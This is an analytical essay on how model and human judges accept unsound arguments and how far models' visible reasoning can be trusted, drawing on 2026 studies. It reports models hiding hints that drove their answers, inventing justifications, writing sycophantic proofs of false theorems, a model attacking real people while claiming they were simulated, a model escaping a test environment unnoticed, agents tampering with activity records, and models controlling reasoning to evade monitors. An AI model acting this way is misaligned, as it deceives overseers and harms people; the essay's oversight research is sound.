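Real training would be messier, since a student never copies its examples perfectly and a developer might notice the falling accuracy or replace the judge. Some evidence also weighs against easy compounding. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations that had already changed people's minds, which is close to the imitation half of the cycle, but this made them barely more persuasive. Combining the fine-tuning with best-of-12 selection brought no significant extra benefit either. But whether someone changes their mind depends on the person as well as the argument, so those conversations may have been a noisy sample of persuasive text. Dalmiere's result suggests that models can learn persuasiveness from examples under other conditions.

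An answer key would break the cycle in this example because it would reject every answer of 15. It would not help with the original one-hour-each ride, where 15 is correct. There, the confident explanation of the false rule would pass the key, and the judge would prefer it because it scores 2.8 and the sound explanation only 1.6.

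## How readily people and model judges accept unsound arguments

The judge in the cyclist example gave a wrong answer 1.8 points of extra credit for a confident explanation. That figure was invented, but researchers have tested real judges for the same effect by showing them an answer with and without an argument for it. In most of these studies, the judge decides whether the answer is right, so the results measure how much an argument increases acceptance of a wrong answer. In studies of proof grading, the judge's task is closer to deciding whether the argument itself is sound.

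### Two ways for a judge to fail

A judge that starts accepting more wrong answers may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or more willing to accept answers of both kinds. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, separates these two explanations. It assumes that each answer gives the judge some impression of correctness, and that the judge accepts any answer whose impression is stronger than a threshold. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but some wrong answers make a stronger impression than some right ones.

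If H is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and F is the share of wrong answers it accepts, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. It gives 0 for 50% and about 1 for 84%, because 84% of the curve lies below one standard deviation above the mean. The discriminability d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make on the judge. The criterion c is the judge's threshold for accepting an answer, measured from the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means the judge leans towards acceptance.

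Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and explanations raise those rates to 95% and 43%. The bottom row of the table shows a different judge for comparison.

| Judge | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| With explanations | 95% | 43% | 1.82 | −0.73 |
| A judge with poorer discrimination | 84% | 41% | 1.22 | −0.38 |

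The explanations left d′ almost unchanged but lowered the threshold for accepting an answer. The judge in the bottom row accepts nearly as many wrong answers because it has lost some of its ability to distinguish them from right ones. A developer can compensate for a lowered threshold by requiring a higher score, but adjusting the threshold can't restore that lost ability.

A judge's overall accuracy can rise even when it becomes more willing to accept wrong answers. In this example, the explanations reduce the judge's accuracy from 80% to 76% if half of the answers are right, but raise it from 88% to about 91% if nine in ten are right. In both cases, the judge misses many more of the errors than it does without explanations.

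### Model judges and ordinary explanations

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang et al., 2026) measured both quantities in 14 models that can read images as well as text. Each judge saw a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The questions covered medical images, charts, and pictures that tempt models to report things that aren't there. The proposed answers came from GPT-5.4 mini, which had answered 180 of these questions, getting 96 wrong and 84 right. The researchers kept each answer fixed and changed only the text beside it, which was either a plain justification written afterwards, the reasoning trace that came with the answer, or an argument using one of 41 persuasion techniques.

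| Text beside the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% | – |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 87.4% | −0.39 |
| Reasoning trace | 71.4% | 88.3% | −0.45 |
| Persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% | −0.39 |

Judges rejected wrong answers less often when the answers came with an explanation. The rejection rate fell by 12.7 percentage points with a plain justification and by 12.5 with deliberate persuasion. The judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) changed little, and that change could have been chance. They had therefore become more willing to accept answers in general, and they were already too willing. Only 47% of the answers were right, but the judges accepted about 67% of all answers when no explanation was given and 78% with plain justifications. Their accuracy fell by less than two points, so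 accuracy alone would barely have revealed the problem.

On average, a model that has only learned to write ordinary explanations can mislead these judges about as well as one that tries to persuade them, so training in persuasion would have added little here. Other models rated the persuasive arguments as more rhetorical than the plain ones, but the judges were not more likely to wrongly accept arguments that used the more rhetorical of the 41 techniques.

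To persuade judges, an explanation has to fit the answer. Generic text with no relevant content made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made all 14 judges stricter. With a relevant explanation, judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one. With generic text, they reversed only 10% of those verdicts, so random variation accounts for some of the reversals but not most.

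When shown explanations, the eight open models rejected wrong answers less often, by about 20 points on average. Four of the six proprietary models dropped by between 4 and 13 points, while the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers. The content of the explanations had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Luna became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Luna's result may not be stable, since it accepted answers more readily on a second set of questions. The average effect also appeared on that set, where plain explanations from another model, Grok 4.6, reduced the judges' rejection of wrong answers by 15.5 points.

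Knowing the answer only partly protects a judge from being persuaded by a wrong one. Cai and colleagues also used 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time when asked directly. The judges rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers to these questions when the answers had no explanation and 77% when they had a persuasive one. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5% of the questions correctly on its own, but its rejection rate still fell by 7 points.

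### Grading proofs

A judge can check the answer to a question about a picture against the picture. In a proof, the argument itself is being judged, so a judge that relies on how well it reads has nothing else to check it against.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with human experts on 272 university-level problems. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 people with doctoral-level training graded the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.9 is a pass and means that the proof is logically complete, with at most minor gaps in exposition. Seven models then graded the same proofs. The table shows results for three of these judges, and its last three columns are calculated from the published rates.

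| Judge | Passed, all proofs | Passed, flawed proofs | Passed, sound proofs | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 88% | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 91% | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 98% | 1.3 | −1.3 |

Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 have similar d′ values, meaning they are about equally able to tell sound proofs from flawed ones. Maverick passed three quarters of the flawed proofs and DeepSeek-V3 about 40%, mostly because Maverick has a lower threshold for passing any proof. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate is the closest to the experts', but this is slightly misleading because its rejections of sound proofs partly offset the flawed proofs it passed.

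These rates allow a rough estimate of what would happen if a developer used such a judge to select training data instead of an answer key. The experts failed about 32% of the proofs. Among the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed, about 17% were flawed, and among those that Llama passed, about 27%. The better judge would halve the flawed share, which is worth having, but one in six of the selected proofs would still teach a bad argument. (The newest judges in this comparison date from late 2025, and current ones may be stricter.)

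Leniency also depended on the subject. Llama's scores in combinatorics were on average 0.36 higher than the experts', but DeepSeek-V3's scores in complex analysis were 0.14 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in complex analysis accept proofs that skip routine steps because they know how to fill them in. Giving GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric, which penalised unexplained use of advanced theorems, did not improve its agreement with the experts. The correlation between its scores and theirs went from 0.69 to 0.67.

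The experts took marks off for false premises and missing assumptions, while the model judges often gave partial credit for persuasive structure. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) describes cases from this benchmark in which judges gave near-perfect scores to false proofs that relied on an algebraic fact made up to force the conclusion.

A false premise can be hard to notice because the reasoning after it may be correct. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-range model, on three research questions. One question was whether two probability measures from quantum field theory are equivalent, which they are not. The model began one proof by asserting that the first is equivalent to a simpler, well-known measure, and called this a fundamental result. That claim is false in three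 dimensions, the case in question, but the model reasoned correctly from it to the wrong answer. A manual check found at least one unjustified claim of this importance in each of the eight proofs. An automated check, with a model as its final judge, caught the problem in only four. Eight proofs are too few for a reliable rate, but the example has the same structure as the arithmetic traces in which errors spread.

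Model judges also struggle when they have an official solution to compare with. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in correct solutions to produce 48 candidate solutions worth 0 to 7 points. They measured agreement with a score on which 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would give, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Two human graders reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70 under ordinary prompting, even with the official solution and marking scheme, and without them the best score was 0.53. (The research team planted the errors and also supplied the human grades, which may have made its graders agree more than outsiders would.)

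The wording of the grading instructions also affected the scores. With the same solutions, official answer and marking scheme, Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.1 points too many on average under one grading template and 2.9 too many under another. Changing the judge made a bigger difference than changing the template. Under a single template, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave about 0.7 points too few and Kimi-K2.5 about 2.2 too many, so the same flawed proof could get a poor grade from one model and a respectable grade from the other.

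Wrong steps may be hard to catch partly because of the text around them. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), models wrote proofs in a simple formal notation, so that a program could find the first real error. The models often wrote steps that they would reject when shown the same inference in isolation. This suggests that a model can know enough to reject a step and still fail to do so in the middle of an argument, although these were the models' own proofs, and judging someone else's may be different.

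### Proofs of false theorems

A request to prove a statement implies that it is true. *BrokenMath* (2025) tests whether models question this by asking them to prove theorems that have been altered to make them false. The best response identifies the statement as false, disproves it and recovers the original theorem. A model may also notice the falsehood without recovering the original, or correct the statement without saying so. The worst response is a made-up proof of the false statement, which the benchmark calls sycophantic. GPT-5 mini classifies each response by majority vote over three calls, and its classifications matched human labels 95% of the time on 250 examples.

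In that October 2025 test, the strongest model wrote a supposed proof of the false statement about 29% of the time, according to Koren. Models have become far better at mathematics since. *Beyond Benchmarks* (May 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It also introduces BrokenArXiv, a set of 87 false statements based on recent research papers, and finds that models still often claim to prove false statements.

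The two results are compatible. Olympiad problems involve proving true statements, so a model never needs to reject one. It could become excellent at that task and still tend to accept whatever it is asked to prove. This is a problem for readers, who may already trust the model because it has given them many correct proofs.

### People reading explanations

The past year's human studies disagree about whether explanations help. The effect seems to depend largely on what other information the reader has.

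Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 American adults to check 15 statements that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the statements were wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only a model's explanation of the statement. People accepted 71.5% of the statements with the article, 64.7% with the paragraphs and 86.5% with the explanation.

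The published averages for acceptance and accuracy are enough to estimate how each group treated right and wrong statements:

| What people saw | Right statements accepted | Wrong statements accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 2.0 | −0.35 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 1.9 | −0.07 |
| Model's explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.8 | −1.15 |

This looks much like the result for model judges. On these estimates, the explanation hardly changed people's ability to tell correct statements from wrong ones, but it made them far more willing to accept a statement as correct. Their overall accuracy was 80.8%, against 85.7% with the article, which wasn't a statistically significant difference, but they were clearly worse at detecting wrong statements.

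Losing the article can't be the whole reason, because the group with three paragraphs had also lost it and became stricter. The instructions may have contributed. They told people that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but the researchers had asked that model to justify the answer. It sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations, so the effect might have been larger if every explanation had supported the answer it accompanied.

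Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high-school graduates problems that they could not easily check. Each person saw eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, four right and four wrong. The study took about 20 minutes, and people earned a small bonus for each answer they judged correctly. The acceptance rates below come from the paper, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

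| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them, raising acceptance whether or not the answer is right. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, while arguments on both sides lowered it by seven. Each group judged roughly 100 wrong answers, so its acceptance rate for them has a margin of error of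 about 10 points, and either difference could be due to chance.

People's opinions of the explanations are more worrying. Of those who saw a one-sided argument, 83% said it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, though a different model had written the argument afterwards and it could hardly have shown the AI's reasoning. Only 56.5% said the same of the actual reasoning traces. Readers were treating plausibility as a sign of faithfulness, which is the confusion Jacovi and Goldberg warn about. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't.

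The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. People answered 48.5% of the questions correctly when they saw only the AI's answer and 72.5% when they also saw its explanation. With explanations, they outperformed the AI, which was right 60% of the time, and more often answered correctly when it was wrong. Explanations by human experts helped less, raising accuracy to 55.5%. The sample was modest (the published statistics imply between 80 and 90 people), but a gain of 24 points is large enough to take seriously.

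LSAT questions generally include everything the reader needs, so someone who reads a bad argument about a short passage can look back and see that the passage doesn't support it. Irons and colleagues' readers had no article to look back at, and Palod and colleagues' readers mostly lacked the physics or mathematics needed to check the arguments. An explanation may therefore help people who can check it and mislead those who can't. This would fit all three studies, but none tested it directly.

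In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Fewer people outperformed the AI with persuasive explanations than with neutral ones or none. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, people overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as the most useful information, whether or not they also saw an explanation. But this reflects only what people said they valued, and Irons and colleagues' results suggest that people who see an explanation without the evidence don't become more cautious.

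### Expertise, time and answering first

Participants in Palod and colleagues' study said how familiar each problem was before seeing the AI's output. Without an explanation, those who said they immediately knew the answer judged the AI's answer correctly 80% of the time, while the rest did so about 47% of the time, no better than chance. But those who said they knew the answer also had to write it down before seeing the AI's, so their advantage could come from expertise, committing to an answer first, or both. The groups were also small, and explanations did not improve the judgments of people who said they already knew the answer.

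Solving a question before judging someone else's answer helps model judges modestly and unevenly. Cai and colleagues had ten judges do this, and they rejected 13% more wrong answers than when they judged persuasive explanations in the usual way. Telling the judges to be conservative raised rejections by 25%. That instruction more than offset the effect of the explanations on Gemma 3-12B, but it made InternVL3.5-8B slightly worse at rejecting wrong answers.

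The experts who graded university proofs spent more than 1,000 hours on about 1,300 proofs, or roughly 45 minutes a proof, and a third expert settled disagreements. Even so, expert grading isn't perfectly consistent. The two graders of the olympiad solutions gave exactly the same mark only 58% of the time, though they were within one point of each other in 85% of cases.

None of these studies randomly assigned readers different amounts of time, so the effect of time alone is uncertain. Wen and colleagues' readers used their full three minutes and still accepted more wrong answers after the model's reward training, which suggests that a little effort is not enough. Explanations can also lead people to make less effort. Irons and colleagues' participants took about 46 seconds per correct judgement with the article and 25 with the explanation, but they were about equally confident, rating their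 confidence at 4.1 out of 5 with the article and 4.2 with the explanation.

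## How far current models' visible reasoning can be trusted

In a study by Palod and colleagues, readers often mistook an argument written after the answer for an account of how the model had reached it. Careful reading can't correct that mistake, because an invented account of a model's reasoning can look just like a real one. Researchers measure faithfulness by changing something in the question or the reasoning trace and checking whether the answer changes.

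### Three kinds of test

Take the cyclist who rides for an hour at 10 km/h and an hour at 20 km/h, and averages 15 km/h.

In a hint test, a researcher asks a model the same question with and without an added remark, such as "a professor thinks the answer is 18". If the model switches to 18 when the remark is added, the remark probably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the remark. The score is the share of switched answers whose traces mention it.

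A low score shows that traces leave out something that mattered, but Barez and colleagues point out that a high score is weak evidence about the rest of the trace, because other steps may have had no effect and other influences may be missing. Chance can also distort the score. Suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option, but 20 of them would have switched on a second try without the hint. If 25 traces mention the hint, the score is 25%, but the rate among answers the hint changed could be as high as 25 out of 80, or 31%.

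An editing test changes the trace instead. The researcher might replace "30 km" with "36 km" and see whether the model now answers 18, or cut the trace short and ask for the answer at once. If the answer changes, the model was probably using the text. But the answer can also change because the edited text is so unlike the model's own that its behaviour becomes unpredictable, and Barez and colleagues say that telling these two explanations apart is still an open problem. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the step, or it may have another way to reach the answer. In one example, a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its trace, possibly because it remembered the answer.

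The third test compares answers to paired questions. The researcher asks in one conversation whether the cyclist's average was above 14 km/h, and in another whether it was below. If the model argues for "yes" both times, at least one of the arguments has a false conclusion, and a habit of saying yes may have produced both. This test needs no planted hint, which brings it closer to ordinary use. But it can't identify which trace is unfaithful, and it takes repeated trials to rule out a random slip. It also misses errors that a model makes consistently. On the ride with equal distances, where the true average is about 13.3 km/h, a model that uses the mean-of-speeds rule would get both answers wrong without contradicting itself, because it would say that the average is above 14 and not below it.

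None of these tests checks whether an argument is sound. A model that writes "the professor says 18, so it must be 18" passes the hint test even though its argument is unsound.

### Hints that traces leave out

Two papers from 2023 set the pattern for later work. Barez and colleagues report that Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for their answers but never mentioned the ordering. Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted and paraphrased the reasoning traces of Claude models, and found that the answer depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others.

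In 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason before answering, would mention hints that influenced their answers. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, and others were more troubling, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude mentioned the hints that influenced it 25% of the time and R1 39%. For unauthorised-access hints, the rates were 41% and 19%. Reasoning that left out an influential hint was substantially longer on average than reasoning that mentioned one, so the models weren't omitting hints to save space.

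In another experiment, Anthropic used reinforcement learning to reward models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often they made up an argument for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's illustration, a model is asked which of red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity raises the risk of cancer, and a hint points to fish. The model writes a long argument that fish does, without mentioning the hint. The models learned to use the hints because they were rewarded for it, not because they were given bad examples to copy.

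### How much the score depends on the hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. That is about 29% of the hinted attempts if each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind, which would account for all 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

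Most of these rates are well above Claude's 25%, but part of the gap may come from the scoring. Young applied three automatic scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases and got rates that spanned 12.9 percentage points. For hints that invite the model to agree with somebody, the methods sometimes matched each other barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

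The kind of hint matters even more. Researchers have tested DeepSeek-R1 this way several times. Barez and colleagues cite a test by Chua and Evans, and Young cites one by Cornish and Rogers, who used 445 logic puzzles.

| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | Hints mentioned |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, all hints | 39% |
| Anthropic, unauthorised access and similar | 19% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Cornish and Rogers, harmful hints | 94.6% |
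| Cornish and Rogers, helpful hints | under 2% |

The same model acknowledges hints almost always or almost never, depending on the row, so a single faithfulness score means very little unless we know which hints the test used. The last two rows may differ because a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own working, which gives the model a reason to mention it, while a helpful hint fits in without comment.

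Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. That seems too strong, since an answer is usually shorter than a trace and serves a different purpose. But a user who reads only the answer will miss most of the acknowledgements that appear in the trace.

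### Asking a model to explain itself

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted short pieces of reasoning into the reasoning traces of three models, across 45,000 samples, and this reliably changed the models' answers. They then asked the models 30,000 follow-up questions about why their answers had changed. For the most extreme insertions, the models failed to mention the inserted reasoning over 90% of the time and gave unrelated explanations instead.

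The text in the trace affected the answer, so an overseer who read it would have seen something that influenced the model. If the overseer had only asked the model afterwards, it would usually have given a made-up reason. Hao and colleagues also found that internal directions associated with sycophancy and deception were strongly active while the models wrote these explanations. I would be cautious about calling this lying, because the inserted text sits where the model's own reasoning normally goes, and the model may have no way of knowing that somebody else wrote it.

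### Wrong answers are the hardest case

In practice, an overseer needs to know whether a particular trace is faithful. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested several ways of judging this on 1,303 traces from four models. Human annotators had already labelled each trace as faithful or unfaithful.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful share |
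|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 | 45% |

Someone who knew the right answers could identify unfaithful traces fairly well without reading the reasoning. Calling every trace with a wrong answer unfaithful would catch 69% of the unfaithful traces and clear 71% of the faithful ones. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so guessing scores 0.5. Checking only whether the answer was wrong scored about 0.70. A model judge scored higher (0.78), but none of the purpose-built automatic metrics did.

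When the researchers separated right answers from wrong ones, the judge scored 0.83 on the right answers and the three useful metrics scored between 0.63 and 0.67. On the wrong answers, no metric was detectably better than guessing, and the judge fell to 0.68, or 0.60 to 0.66 within any single model's traces. These methods therefore work worst on wrong answers, where most of the unfaithful traces are. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so a current one might do better. When a model argues for something false, an overseer can't use an automatic metric of this kind to tell whether the argument reflects the model's actual mistaken reasoning or hides some other reason for its answer.

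One of the metrics, based on removing steps, failed in an instructive way. For a trace of T steps that ends in answer a, it is

$$F = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl|\,P(a \mid \text{whole trace}) - P(a \mid \text{trace without step } i)\,\bigr|$$

This score is the average change in the answer's probability when one step is removed. Among traces that reached the right answer, unfaithful ones averaged 0.41 and faithful ones 0.23, even though a faithful trace should score high because its answer depends on its steps. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can fill in a missing step, while a made-up justification no longer supports the answer without one. If we deleted "10 km in the first hour and 20 km in the second make 30 km" from the trace for the cyclist problem, any decent model would still get 15.

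One objection is that the labels came from people. If the annotators were really judging plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg would suspect, the metric may be right and the labels wrong. Angdembay and colleagues partly answer this objection by finding the same reversal in traces that never mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. In one of these, a small Llama model had answered E to an algebra problem without the hint. Given a hint pointing to the right answer, B, it wrote a clean derivation of B that looks just like real problem-solving.

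### Writing on after the answer is settled

A trace can also mislead readers about when the model reached its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied nine open models on seven sets of problems. After each written step, they used the model's internal activity to estimate the probability it assigned to the right answer, and counted the model as committed once that probability passed 30%. They then checked whether the trace had stated the answer yet. The two measures agreed on only 61.9% of steps.

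In 58% of the mismatches, the internal signal had stopped changing but the model kept writing what looked like deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, and cutting the trace at one of them gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. This suggests that much of the text did not help the model reach its answer. On a planning test called ProsQA, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered 98.3% of questions correctly, though the two measures agreed on only about a third of its steps.

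Having an answer before the trace states it is a fairly mild kind of unfaithfulness. People doing a sum also know the answer a moment before they write it down, and a trace can still give the right reasons in the right order. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so it can't show when a model settles on a wrong one. But a model may already have settled on its answer while its trace spends a page comparing alternatives.

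### Why traces may still be informative

The strongest objection to these results is that most of them come from questions a model could have answered without writing out any reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that this is true of its own test, and that planted hints and multiple-choice quizzes are unlike real work. A model's failure to mention a hint might also be weaker evidence against its visible reasoning than it seems.

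A hint can bias a model's reasoning without replacing it. While writing a trace, a model makes many small choices, such as which fact to bring up or whether to double-check a claim. Suppose nine of these choices each favour option A or option B, and the majority decides the answer. If each choice is a coin toss, A wins half the time. If a hint raises the chance of favouring A to 60% for each choice, A wins 73% of the time, and with 25 choices it wins 85%. No single step looks odd, and every step counts towards the answer. A reader of the trace can see the considerations that decided the answer, but not how the hint influenced them.

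A trace that omits an influential hint is incomplete, but it would be wrong to call it a sham. A doctor who glances at a colleague's note before examining a patient might write up the examination accurately and never mention the note. Barez and colleagues count such an omission as a failure of faithfulness, but they also cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. According to Angdembay and colleagues, Zaman and Srivastava showed that unmentioned hints still affect the answer through the written reasoning. If so, a trace can fail a hint test but pass an editing test. A model can also omit a hint without any motive to hide it, because training rewards writing whatever helps it reach the right answer, and repeating a professor's opinion often doesn't help.

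The best reason for optimism about visible reasoning comes from hard tasks. A model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so it has to write down intermediate results to use them later. Xin's models could not track four or more swaps of letters between boxes without writing out the arrangements. If an AI system needed that much calculation to do something harmful, some of the calculation should appear in the trace.

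*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read a model's reasoning outperform those that watch only its actions, and that longer traces are usually easier to monitor. Anthropic's finding that unfaithful traces were longer is compatible with this, because the two studies measured different things. A trace can help an overseer catch bad behaviour and still leave out a hint the model used. OpenAI found something similar with its GPT-6 Astra model, according to the system card (the safety document OpenAI published for the model) quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI tested whether Astra could work on an unrelated maths problem unnoticed during another task, and a monitor looking for such work detected it every time.

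The gentle-push account doesn't cover every case. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model's derivation needed a cosine of 0.8 to reach 4, so the model stated that the cosine was 0.8. When researchers traced the model's internal activity, they found that it had worked backwards from the hint and that the derivation had no influence on the answer.

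### Easy conclusions need no working

Having to write down its reasoning limits what a model can work out in secret much more than it limits what the model can argue for.

Tracking the letters and boxes takes a chain of results, each of which depends on the one before. But the model needs no such chain to answer "Fish raises the risk of cancer", because it can take that claim straight from the hint and then write a series of plausible sentences that support it. The real reason for the answer never has to appear, because no later step uses it. The mean-of-speeds rule doesn't need a chain either, since it fits on one line. That line contains all the reasoning, but an overseer who reads it without knowing that the rule is false will still accept the argument.

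In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated too, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

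Those two responses amount to a paired-question test, and the model failed it. They don't prove that it recognised the flaw in its argument during the attack. But concluding that "these people are simulated" required no calculation, and the bad argument for it was visible. A monitor that checked the argument could have rejected it, while one that accepted any harmless-sounding reason would have let the attack continue. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models and warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

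### The picture in December 2026

Before Astra, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to interpret and monitor. Recent assessments are less positive. UK AISI defines monitorability as how well outsiders can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. This is broader than faithfulness and has no direct connection with soundness. On 2 December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

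The most important change for visible reasoning is that models can now do much more without it. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the assessment, GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. When UK AISI first tested Astra, it warned that its estimate might be inflated because the model had already seen some of the problems. If the new figure is roughly right, the argument that models must write out their reasoning on hard tasks now applies only to much harder tasks than before.

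Models have also become better at following instructions about what their reasoning may contain. In one of OpenAI's tests, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in 1.7% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and Astra in 60.9%. UK AISI found the same trend, although models still struggle to follow these instructions over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI tested only what models can do when told to, and gave no figure for how often they control their reasoning this way in ordinary use.

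Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96% of episodes. This is harmless in itself, but the reasoning a model writes when it suspects a test may be a poor guide to what it writes at other times. Anthropic looked for signs of this suspicion inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge linked internal awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema complains, the company's system card gives little indication of whether that awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

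(The assessment's most striking figure doesn't concern reasoning at all. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.2 got out of the weakest simulated test environment without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor in that test watched only actions. The model also refused to try in 64% of episodes, so the successes come to about 16% of the total.)

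Google DeepMind also says that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a significant decline in monitorability for Astra. Astra's reasoning traces were still useful, however, in the kind of case that overseers worry about most. OpenAI disclosed that Astra agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but the agents openly described what they were doing in their reasoning, and METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that they had successfully altered the reasoning itself.

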